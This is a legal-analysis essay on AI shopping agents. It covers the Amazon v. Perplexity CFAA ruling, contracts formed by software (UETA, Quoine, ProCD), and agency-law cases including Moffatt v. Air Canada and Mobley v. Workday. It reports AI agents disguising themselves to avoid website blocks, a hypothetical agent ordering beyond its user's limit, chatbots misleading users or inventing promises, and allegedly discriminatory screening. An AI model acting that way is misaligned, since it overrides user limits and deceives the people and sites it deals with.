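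### The case for Amazon

The finding that software is not a person does not determine whether the customer or Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity could be the user because the word "whoever" includes companies as well as individuals, and companies often act through machines. The finding about whose computer communicated with Amazon decided between the two.

Amazon has a reasonable argument that Perplexity was using the tool too. After a customer asks for shoes, somebody has to choose the search terms, the listing and the buttons to click, and the customer may choose none of them. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed its navigation. Autofill, to which Perplexity compared the Assistant, doesn't help decide which shoes to buy. Perplexity also gets information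 from the visit, since the screenshots show pages behind a customer's password.

The argument is even stronger under the California statute, which covers anyone who causes access. If Perplexity's server sends an instruction to click and the customer's browser then sends a request to Amazon, Perplexity has in an ordinary sense caused the access. The customer has caused it too, but the statute does not obviously require a single responsible person. The panel answered that the inquiry still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access", which doesn't explain why only the customer qualifies. California's own courts could read the statute differently.

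Amazon can also appeal to the owner's right to choose its visitors. It had plainly told Perplexity to stay away, and Perplexity declined to identify its software in a way that would have let Amazon enforce this. When Meta released a similar assistant in September, an Amazon spokesperson argued that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part. She compared them to food-delivery apps and restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In a comment on McCarthy's post about the ruling, Goldman accepts that website operators need some power to fend off hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

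Lenity is a better ground for the result than the statement about tools. The 1986 law can reasonably be read either way, and a court has good reason to choose the narrower reading when a person might go to prison under a doubtful one. The panel's concern for customers is harder to reconcile with its conclusion. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, she is also the one who needs authorisation. *Power Ventures* protects her to some extent, because breaking Amazon's terms is not enough to violate the CFAA. Her position would be less secure if Amazon wrote to her personally and withdrew her permission to use the account with an AI agent. The panel's reading of "access" does not rule out a CFAA claim against her.

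### How far the holding goes

The panel limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether a developer with more control over its AI agent might count as entering a website. It found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and a fuller record could lead to a different finding.

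The panel said its ruling did not cover tort claims, but *Intel v. Hamidi* would make a trespass claim difficult. A shopping assistant that loads pages at roughly the rate of a human shopper puts little strain on Amazon's computers. Amazon would need evidence of a heavier load, or would have to argue, as eBay did, that many such assistants together could slow the site. A contract claim is more promising. The panel wrote in a footnote that its ruling does not affect Amazon's power to regulate access through terms of service "for its users". But Perplexity is not the customer, so even a clear breach by the customer would not automatically make Perplexity liable.

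Some commentators read the ruling more broadly than its text allows. Rijo writes that retailers and publishers "now face agent traffic no statute lets them bar", but the panel considered only two statutes and one AI agent design. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, says Amazon relied on its terms against Meta because the CFAA "was gone". That may fairly describe Amazon's immediate options against browser assistants in the western states, but the CFAA remains available against software that contacts a website directly.

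EFF calls the panel's reading a "commonsense technical interpretation" and agrees that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. This goes a little further than the panel did, because it makes user operation sound like a general fact about such products. Law firms have mostly read the ruling narrowly. Ropes & Gray warns developers that it is no "safe harbor", and Cooley points out that more control by the developer, or direct contact between servers, might change the result. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), written for retailers, calls the ruling an "early and influential guidepost".

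McCarthy welcomes the ruling but notes that it did not overrule *Power Ventures*, as some critics had wanted. A three-judge panel had no power to do so. Because the panel distinguished *Power Ventures* instead, two rules are in force in the same nine states. A website can withdraw permission from an outside company even if the user consents, but the company needs that permission only if it is the one entering the site. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make sure that someone else is legally the one entering.

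### After the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It called Perplexity's software "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place. Appeals courts rarely rehear cases, and a refusal does not mean that the other judges agree with the panel's reasoning.

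The suit then continued in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. Constantin reports that the new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had been contacting Amazon directly, it would disprove the main fact the panel used to distinguish *Power Ventures*. The panel's ruling would remain precedent, because it depends on the facts the panel assumed, but it might no longer protect Perplexity.

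Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider struggle over who controls the relationship with the customer.

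The Muse episode suggests that a website can sometimes recognise an AI agent that does not announce itself. A website needs no court order to block an agent by technical means, so losing a CFAA claim does not oblige Amazon to serve every assistant. The legal question arises again if a developer works around the block, as Power Ventures did by changing IP addresses.

### An agent on the developer's own servers

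Much of the panel's reasoning depends on where the Comet browser runs. Suppose Perplexity moved it from the customer's computer to its own data centre. The customer could then use her phone to ask for shoes, turn the phone off, and let the browser log in to her account. She would give the same instruction and get the same shoes, and Amazon would receive much the same sequence of requests, but from Perplexity's computers.

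The panel said that the customer enters Amazon's site because she directs the tool and because her computer makes the connection. Both reasons apply to Comet as the judges understood it, so they didn't have to choose between them. For agents designed differently, the two reasons can lead to different answers about who enters the site.

| Design | Computer that contacts Amazon | Who enters, judging by the connection | Who enters, judging by the instruction |
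|---|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, as the panel understood it | Customer's | Customer | Customer |
| The same assistant in the developer's data centre | Developer's | Developer | Customer |
| Software on the customer's computer that picks Amazon itself while she sleeps | Customer's | Customer | Unclear |
| A program in the data centre that collects prices for the developer | Developer's | Developer | Developer |

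A trial judge in the Ninth Circuit would probably find that the developer enters the website in the second design. Power Ventures' users had also asked it to act for them, and the panel distinguished the cases by that company's direct contact with Facebook. If Amazon had already sent a letter withdrawing permission, it would then have a good argument that the developer lacked authorisation. It would still have to prove the rest of its claim, including the $5,000 loss.

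This result is hard to justify by the statute's purpose, because the data-centre version is no more like hacking than the local one and the customer consents equally in both. A rule based only on the connection would also cover too much. An employee who works through a remote desktop visits websites from a computer in the company's data centre, but few people would say the data centre's operator was the visitor.

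Older cases support both sides. Goldman mentions the *Cablevision* ruling on a remote video recorder, in which a court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the cable company owned the recording equipment. He contrasts it with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. He thinks the Ninth Circuit's approach encourages courts to examine how much each software provider does. Under that approach, a provider becomes the legal actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line", and he expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

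The panel called its holding narrow, but it could have a much broader effect on engineering. Companies can respond to the ruling faster than courts can refine it. Ropes & Gray tells developers that a design is less likely to raise CFAA problems if the user's device remains the point of contact. A developer who follows that advice may keep the browser on the customer's computer even where a data centre would be cheaper or more reliable. Once many products work this way, a later court that preferred a different test would disrupt designs that companies had adopted to comply with the first one.

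### A presumption of authorisation

Perplexity's public defence would avoid the question of who enters. According to CX Dive, the company accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", meaning an assistant or employee who acts for the customer. As a legal rule, this would be a presumption of authorisation. A court would assume that software has permission to do what a customer has asked it to do in her account, if she could do it there herself, unless the website showed a good reason to exclude the software. Because the rule concerns permission, where the browser runs would no longer matter.

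Amazon might overcome the presumption with evidence that an assistant handled passwords carelessly or hid its identity to avoid security checks. Lost advertising revenue would presumably not be enough. Under *Power Ventures*, by contrast, a website can withdraw permission for almost any reason, so the customer's wishes do not matter once the letter has arrived.

The presumption would burden websites. A shop does not usually have to justify turning away a stranger who offers to run errands for its customers. Because security threats move faster than lawsuits, a retailer that had to prove each danger might have to admit harmful software in the meantime. Judges would need technical evidence to separate real risks from pretexts, and the evidence in Amazon's case was thin even after a hearing and an appeal. Requiring AI agents to identify themselves would reduce some of these difficulties but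 also make it easier for websites to block all agents.

The Ninth Circuit did not consider such a rule because it did not address authorisation. Trial judges and ordinary panels in its region are bound by *Power Ventures*, so in cases which that decision covers, only a larger bench of the same court, the Supreme Court or Congress could adopt the rule. Unless the rule also overrode contracts, Amazon could still forbid AI agents in its customer terms and close the accounts of customers who used them.

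## Contracts made by software

Amazon can rely on terms that its customers accepted when they opened their accounts. But a customer who uses an AI agent to buy from a shop she has not used before may never see the page where the agent accepts the seller's terms. Courts will have to decide whether she has agreed to those terms and whether she must pay for goods she did not mean to order.

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to buy 10 printer cartridges for under $500. The agent finds a ten-pack at $450, enters 10 as the quantity, and orders 100 cartridges for $4,500. At checkout it ticks a box accepting the shop's terms, which require all disputes to go to arbitration. The customer learns of the order when the boxes arrive.

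### Assent without a person watching

A contract normally needs an offer, which is a proposal that becomes binding if the other side agrees to it, and an acceptance. Each side has to show assent, meaning agreement to the terms. Common-law courts mostly judge assent by outward signs, so a shopper who clicks "buy" while thinking of something else has still agreed to the purchase. Software can produce the same outward signs, but when nobody is watching it, no human knows at that moment that a contract exists or what its terms are.

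An English court dealt with a simple version of this problem in a 1971 case about a car park's ticket machine, recounted in the Singapore Court of Appeal's ruling on cryptocurrency trades, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by putting in money. In 2007 another English court applied similar reasoning to software that priced and issued insurance policies automatically. Because the insurer had set the criteria in advance, it was bound by each policy even before any of its staff knew of the sale. The user of an AI agent decides much less in advance. She names a goal, and the software chooses which shop to use, what to order and which terms to accept.

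### Two American precedents

In the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), a case from Kansas, an insurer tried to blame its computer for reinstating a policy. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed for non-payment. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Without those facts, State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, about 45 minutes before the accident.

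More than a month later, State Farm told Bockhorst that he had no cover. It argued in court that the computer had made the reinstatement unavoidable. The judges disagreed, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." They ruled on the narrower ground that, under Kansas law, a company that knows the facts can give up a right by its conduct. State Farm's adjuster and claims superintendent knew about the accident by 6 October, and the reinstatement notice went out on 10 October.

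A shop could quote the sentence about computers against the cartridge buyer. The buyer could distinguish the case, because she did not know about the order before it went through and had left nothing out of her instruction.

The other early precedent concerns terms that customers had not read before paying. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on disc to consumers for about $150 and charged businesses more. A licence inside the consumer box allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version in 1994 and resold the data online. A trial judge ruled for him, reasoning that nobody can agree to hidden terms.

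The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), holding that a seller may choose what conduct will count as acceptance. ProCD's software displayed the licence on the screen and would not run until the user indicated acceptance, and Zeidenberg could have returned the package for a refund.

The judges in *ProCD* knew of only three earlier cases that touched on such licences, and none had directly addressed whether they were valid. WilmerHale's *Intellectual Property Law Bulletin* described *ProCD* that summer as the first published decision on the question. A year later the same court enforced an arbitration clause that came in the box with a computer, against buyers who had kept the machine for more than 30 days. Washington state's highest court followed *ProCD* in 2000, while a federal trial judge in Kansas refused to. Neither court was bound by *ProCD*,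 so the rule probably spread at least partly because judges found it convincing.

Under *ProCD*, the cartridge buyer's next step could matter more than her software's click. If the shop encloses its terms and offers a refund, and she keeps the cartridges, she has arguably accepted the arbitration clause herself. The reasoning favours her if she returns everything at once, because the Seventh Circuit relied on the buyer's chance to read the terms and reject them.

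### The machine as a tool

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), through which most American states deal with automated contracts. The Act removes objections to electronic form and leaves most other questions to ordinary contract law. According to its preface, it is not a general contracting statute.

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". A shop's checkout page fits the definition, and so does an AI shopping agent. Under the official comment, such a program is a tool with no will of its own, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters added that programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The comment does not bind judges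 as the statute does, but it gives them a reason to revisit early rulings.

Section 9 covers attribution, which means treating a machine's act as the act of a particular person. An electronic order is attributed to a person if it was her act, and under the comment her acts include those of her electronic agent. The comment gives the example of a computer that orders goods when it receives certain stock information. The cartridge order is similar, except that the computer's owner in the example had programmed it to place that order. Section 9 also makes the effect of an order depend on its context, so attribution alone does not oblige the customer to pay for 100 cartridges.

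Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. A customer therefore cannot escape the contract merely by showing that nobody saw the order. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The law firm Proskauer objects that this seems to assume that the developer who programs an AI agent and the customer who uses it share one intention. The developer might, for example, steer purchases towards a preferred shop. Proskauer nevertheless reads the statute as making the user responsible by default.

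### A mistake by the buyer's own agent

Section 10 has separate rules for three kinds of mistake.

| Kind of mistake | Rule | The cartridge order |
|---|---|---|
| One that an agreed check would have caught | A party that carried out the check can cancel if the other party did not | Helps the customer only if she and the shop had agreed on such a check |
| A human error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent | The person can cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them | Would help if she had typed the wrong quantity herself |
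| Any other change or error | The parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply | Probably governs the AI agent's order |

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the human-error rule more generously, as letting people cancel purchases by their AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The wording of the statute contradicts this reading. The rule covers only an error "made by the individual" while dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". In the cartridge order, the buyer's own software made the error. The official comment confirms that the rule applies only to human error.

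The drafters imagined a similar case in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. They classified this as a "change" under section 10, but the human-error rule gives the buyer no right to cancel it.

The customer could reply that the AI agent belongs to its developer, whose servers direct it, so she was dealing with another person's electronic agent. This argument would suit a customer who had mistyped her instruction, but the cartridge buyer's instruction was clear. Accepting it would also make the shop lose a sale because the developer had failed to offer a correction. Extending the rule might not help much, because an AI agent that has misread a listing may well click through a confirmation page too.

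That leaves the customer with the law of mistake, which the shop cannot exclude by contract. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party who alone was mistaken can cancel if the mistake concerns a basic assumption and seriously affects the bargain. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcement would be unconscionable. A party who bore the risk of the mistake cannot cancel, and the shop will argue that the customer took that risk when she let software spend her money unsupervised. If the agent sent the shop a record of her instruction with the order, as some new payment protocols allow, that record would be her best evidence.

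### E-SIGN and the United Nations model law

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 settles less than the state statutes. Under the Act, a contract does not lose its effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable. For the cartridge order, E-SIGN therefore removes the objection that software helped to form the contract, but leaves open the main dispute, which is about attribution. The Act matters most in New York, the only state that has not adopted the uniform act. New York's statute does not mention electronic agents, and Proskauer suggests that a New York judge might apply E-SIGN or consult the uniform act and its comments.

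UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) as a template for national legislatures, with autonomous systems in mind. According to Kern's *From Code to Consent*, UNCITRAL's earlier texts recognised automated messages but did not properly deal with unforeseen ones. The model law covers both deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and software that does not. Its drafters avoided the word "decision" because it might imply that a machine has a will.

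Under the model law, the parties can agree in advance on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The cartridge order would thus be attributed to the customer, and the dispute would be about what the shop should have realised. An order for 100 cartridges might look routine to a shop that supplies offices.

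Some lawyers reach a similar result without new legislation. Kern reports that the prevailing view in Germany treats AI as the user's tool and holds her to whatever looks to the seller like her binding statement. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), a note by the British law firm Cripps, argues that this is fair because a merchant cannot tell whether a customer is using AI, while the customer controls what she uses it for. The point about merchants is becoming weaker, since Amazon detected and blocked Meta's assistant in September.

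### Trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine* is the most detailed ruling on mistakes in contracts between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the number of offers on its own exchange gradually fell.

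On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

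Quoine argued that the two customers had made a mistake that invalidated the contracts. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew this. Judges also have a more flexible power, under the body of law called equity, to set a contract aside if the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

The Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, ruled for B2C2 on the contracts by four votes to one. The majority held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would function properly, but had made no mistake about a term of the contracts, because both programs had worked as their programmers intended.

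The majority also considered whose knowledge would matter if there had been a relevant mistake. No person knew of the trades as they happened, so the judges looked to the programmer. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the software, that only a mistaken party would ever accept its offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Anything he or the person running the software learned before the contract was formed would also count. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm in extreme conditions. He had thought trades at that price unlikely.

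The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the court should ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had seen the trades as they took place. The answer seemed obvious to him, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Both sides recognised a fundamental mistake as soon as they looked, and Quoine could still reverse the trades without harming anyone else. The majority thought it artificial to imagine B2C2 checking the trades as they happened, since the parties had chosen a way of trading that did not include such a check.

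The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, while Mance's is closer to ordinary ideas of fairness but depends on the mistake being glaring. Mance's approach might not help the cartridge buyer, because a shop manager looking at an order for 100 cartridges at the normal price might see nothing wrong. Under the majority's approach, the buyer has one advantage over Quoine's customers, because her software did not follow her instructions on quantity, which is a term of the contract. She would still have to prove knowledge on the shop's side, and whoever programmed its checkout had probably never thought about AI agents that confuse packs with single cartridges.

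### When no programmer chose the behaviour

Boonen typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so a court could ask him why he chose it. The majority said the deterministic design of B2C2's software was significant to its analysis. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts such programs with AI systems whose output can vary for the same input. The trial judge in *Quoine* also expected the law to develop further for machines that might have "a mind of their own". SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* notes that he cited an English judge who was confident that courts can identify the governing mind of a robot, as they already do for companies.

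Varying output is only part of the difficulty. A developer can make an AI system give the same answer every time without having chosen that answer, because the behaviour comes from training. The engineers who trained the cartridge buyer's agent had probably never heard of the shop, and the buyer herself wrote only one sentence.

Suppose the shop's pricing software also learns by trial and error, and raises its prices because AI agents often pay ten times the usual amount. The shop profits from their mistakes, although no programmer foresaw or wanted this. On a literal reading of the Singapore test, nobody had the necessary knowledge, so the sales stand. That reading would give owners more protection when their software is less well understood.

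The majority's reasoning leaves some room to avoid that result. A manager who noticed the pattern and let the software continue would have relevant knowledge. Because equity also considers what a person should have known, a later court might expect owners to monitor software that learns. That court could also distinguish *Quoine*, since the majority tied its test closely to deterministic programs. This should make the precedent easier to confine than one written in general terms.

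### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China had to decide whether a company must honour a promise that its chatbot made and nobody at the company had planned. In June 2025 a user asked the chatbot about a university and got the wrong location for its campus. The chatbot then produced text defending the answer, promising 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggesting that the user sue in the Hangzhou court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*.

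The court dismissed the case in January 2026. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the court found the promise did not express legal intent. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the chatbot was not authorised to make binding promises. According to Sixth Tone, the judges classified the chatbot's answers as a service, not a product, so a user who relies on a false answer must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

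This seems hard to reconcile with *Bockhorst*, or with the Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements about fares. One explanation is that the companies used their software for different purposes. State Farm's computer issued insurance policies, and Air Canada's chatbot gave customers information about the airline's own prices. The Chinese chatbot answered general questions, and few people would expect its developer to pay 100,000 yuan if an answer was wrong.

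On that reading, the ruling does little to help the cartridge buyer. She never authorised an order for 100, but she did use the agent to buy for her, and the shop had reason to take its order seriously. How far her private limit counts against the shop depends on the agency law rules of actual and apparent authority.

### The arbitration clause

Even if the customer has to pay for some cartridges, she may not have agreed to arbitration. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) separates the authority to buy something from assent to the terms that come with it. It can also be unclear which event would count as her assent. She might have instructed the agent weeks before it chose a shop, and the shop might have changed its terms in between.

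The requirement of conspicuous notice, which xAI's terms failed in 2026, fits software poorly because software can read faint grey text as easily as black. If a court treated the customer as having read everything her agent could read, even a badly designed page would bind her. If the court instead required that a person had a chance to see the terms, shops could enforce very few of the terms that AI agents accept.

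Patel expects courts to avoid rejecting standard terms wholesale. But because the customer was absent when the terms appeared, he thinks she has a stronger argument that the process was unfair than someone who clicked the box herself. To show that a clause is unconscionable, however, she would usually also have to prove that its content is unfair, and an arbitration clause doesn't become harsher because software accepted it.

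No court appears to have decided a case like the cartridge order. Patel mentions none in an analysis published in April 2026, and in August the Ninth Circuit found hardly any case law on AI agents. Arbitration may delay an answer further. Under federal law, a judge normally decides whether the parties formed an arbitration agreement. If they did, the arbitrator usually decides whether a mistake undoes the whole contract. The first published rulings could therefore establish that an AI agent's click binds its user to arbitration, while private arbitrators decide who pays for the 90 extra cartridges.

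## Agency law and responsibility for what an AI system does

Suppose the cartridge buyer had sent a human assistant to the shop with the same instruction, and the assistant had ordered 100 cartridges instead of 10. Courts have for centuries decided who pays for that kind of mistake by using agency law, which determines when one person's acts count as another's. Its rules fit software badly because they were designed for cases in which everyone involved is a person. Judges have still begun to use the vocabulary of agency in AI cases, and in the leading American case "agent" describes the company that sells the software.

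### How agency law assigns responsibility

The assistant becomes the buyer's legal agent if she asks him to act for her, he agrees, and she keeps the right to give him instructions. They don't need a written contract, and he may work for free. The shop's sales clerk is not her agent, even if he helps her, because he works for the shop.

The assistant's authority determines what he can commit the buyer to. Actual authority covers whatever he reasonably believes she wants, judging by what she has said and done. He had no actual authority for this order, because she had set a limit of 10 cartridges and $500. Apparent authority, which protects the shop, exists if something the buyer did led the shop to reasonably believe that the assistant was allowed to place the order. If she had paid for several large orders he placed earlier, the shop could probably hold her to this one despite her private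 limit. A shop that had never dealt with her would have a weaker case, because the assistant's own assurances are not enough to create apparent authority.

The buyer can also become bound afterwards, by ratification. If she learns what happened and then starts using the cartridges, she has approved the order by her conduct. She must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. If she refuses, the shop can usually sue the assistant, because the law treats him as having promised that he had authority.

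A separate rule covers accidents. An employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful in choosing and supervising them. The rule applies to workers whose employer has the right to control how they do the job, and generally not to independent contractors. The employee is also liable, so the injured person can sue either of them. If an AI agent took the employee's place, the injured person could sue the employer but not the agent.

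### Why a program counts as an instrument

The Restatement (Third) of Agency excludes software from these rules. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's official comment: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A program cannot consent or owe duties. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents, but he notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. The Restatement's drafters cited one article for their view and none of the earlier scholarship against it.

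The classification could change who pays for the cartridges. If the software is an instrument, the order is the buyer's own, and she has to rely on the law of mistake to escape it. If a court applied the rules on authority by analogy, she could argue that the software had no authority to spend $4,500. The shop would then need to show apparent authority. If it failed, it could not sue the software instead, as it might sue a human assistant.

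Scholars disagree about whether that would be an improvement. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law suits AI systems because it already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to disobey. Simon Chesterman objects that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so the doctrine stops helping victims when a system acts most independently. Both describe the doctrine accurately but differ over whether the user or the outsider should bear the loss when a system disobeys. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. That would be hard on shops, which usually cannot tell how autonomous a customer's software is.

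### What the tribunal decided about Air Canada's chatbot

The most famous ruling on a company's responsibility for an AI system, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did not depend on agency law. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction in time. The airline refused, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

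Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to prove five things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. It made an untrue or misleading statement.
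3. It was careless in making the statement.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The claimant lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers called this submission remarkable. He took it to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, so the famous phrase is his interpretation of the airline's argument. The argument would have been weak even for a human representative, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers with actual or apparent authority. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada would have been just as responsible for a false statement on an ordinary page.

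Rivers's finding of carelessness has less support than the result suggests. Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not provide the relevant parts of the contract terms it relied on. He reasoned mainly that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. An airline with good records of how it tested its chatbot could ask a later court to distinguish the case. But Rivers also wrote that the airline was responsible for "all the information on its website", which sounds like a stricter rule than reasonable care.

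### How a small claim became famous

The Air Canada ruling came out on 14 February 2024 and binds no court. Nine days later the BBC published an article on what it meant for travellers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), published in an American law journal, cites that article as its source for the case. Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, and the chatbot was wrong about when a customer could claim one. The paper instead says that the software "promised a price that the airline did not want to offer". This wording makes a careless statement sound like a contractual promise, which a different body of law governs.

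The case probably became widely cited partly because it was one of the first of its kind, its facts are easy to follow, and the written reasons are nine pages long and free to read. The small amount at stake may also have helped. Air Canada had little reason to pay for a challenge in a higher court over $812.02, and such a challenge might have produced a more authoritative decision to cite instead. Lawyers who need an example now find this case first, and each new citation makes it easier to find.

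That is a mild form of increasing returns, but the ruling's fame is poor evidence that it has changed the law. A company that publishes a false statement about its own fares would probably lose in most courts even without *Moffatt*. The ruling would matter more if courts applied it to software that takes actions, such as issuing a refund nobody approved. Rivers had no reason to consider such software, since the chatbot only gave information.

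### The vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court used the law of agency and applied the term "agent" to a company, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time, once within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him.

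The federal statutes Mobley relied on forbid discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other regions had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer gives it a task that employers traditionally perform. Lin counted rejecting job applicants as such a task.

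Lin distinguished Workday's software from ordinary office programs. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in the decision. An email provider that delivers rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools, however, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. She found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

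To illustrate her concern, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers use the tool without knowing this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers could not succeed unless they knew. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be.

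The legal agent in this order is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, so the Restatement's objection to treating software as an agent does not arise. Lin's test also differs from the common-law one. She treated the fact that Workday's tools were not alleged to be under its customers' tight control as a reason to hold Workday separately liable, whereas at common law a principal's right of control helps make someone an agent. Lin was therefore interpreting discrimination statutes, and her order does not imply that Workday could, for example, sign contracts on an employer's behalf.

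An appeals court might disagree with Lin. Workday argued that the words "any agent" make employers liable for their agents but do not make the agents themselves liable. Lin held that Workday had waived this argument by first raising it at the hearing, and she also rejected it on the merits. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit had refused to hold individual supervisors liable under two of the statutes at issue in the Workday case. Lin distinguished that ruling because it concerned individuals with limited resources whom their employers already controlled.

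The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. It let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever the intention. The law firm Seyfarth told clients that "there is now precedent for AI vendors to face direct liability", which overstates the effect of a trial judge's order on a motion to dismiss.

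### From one applicant to 15,000

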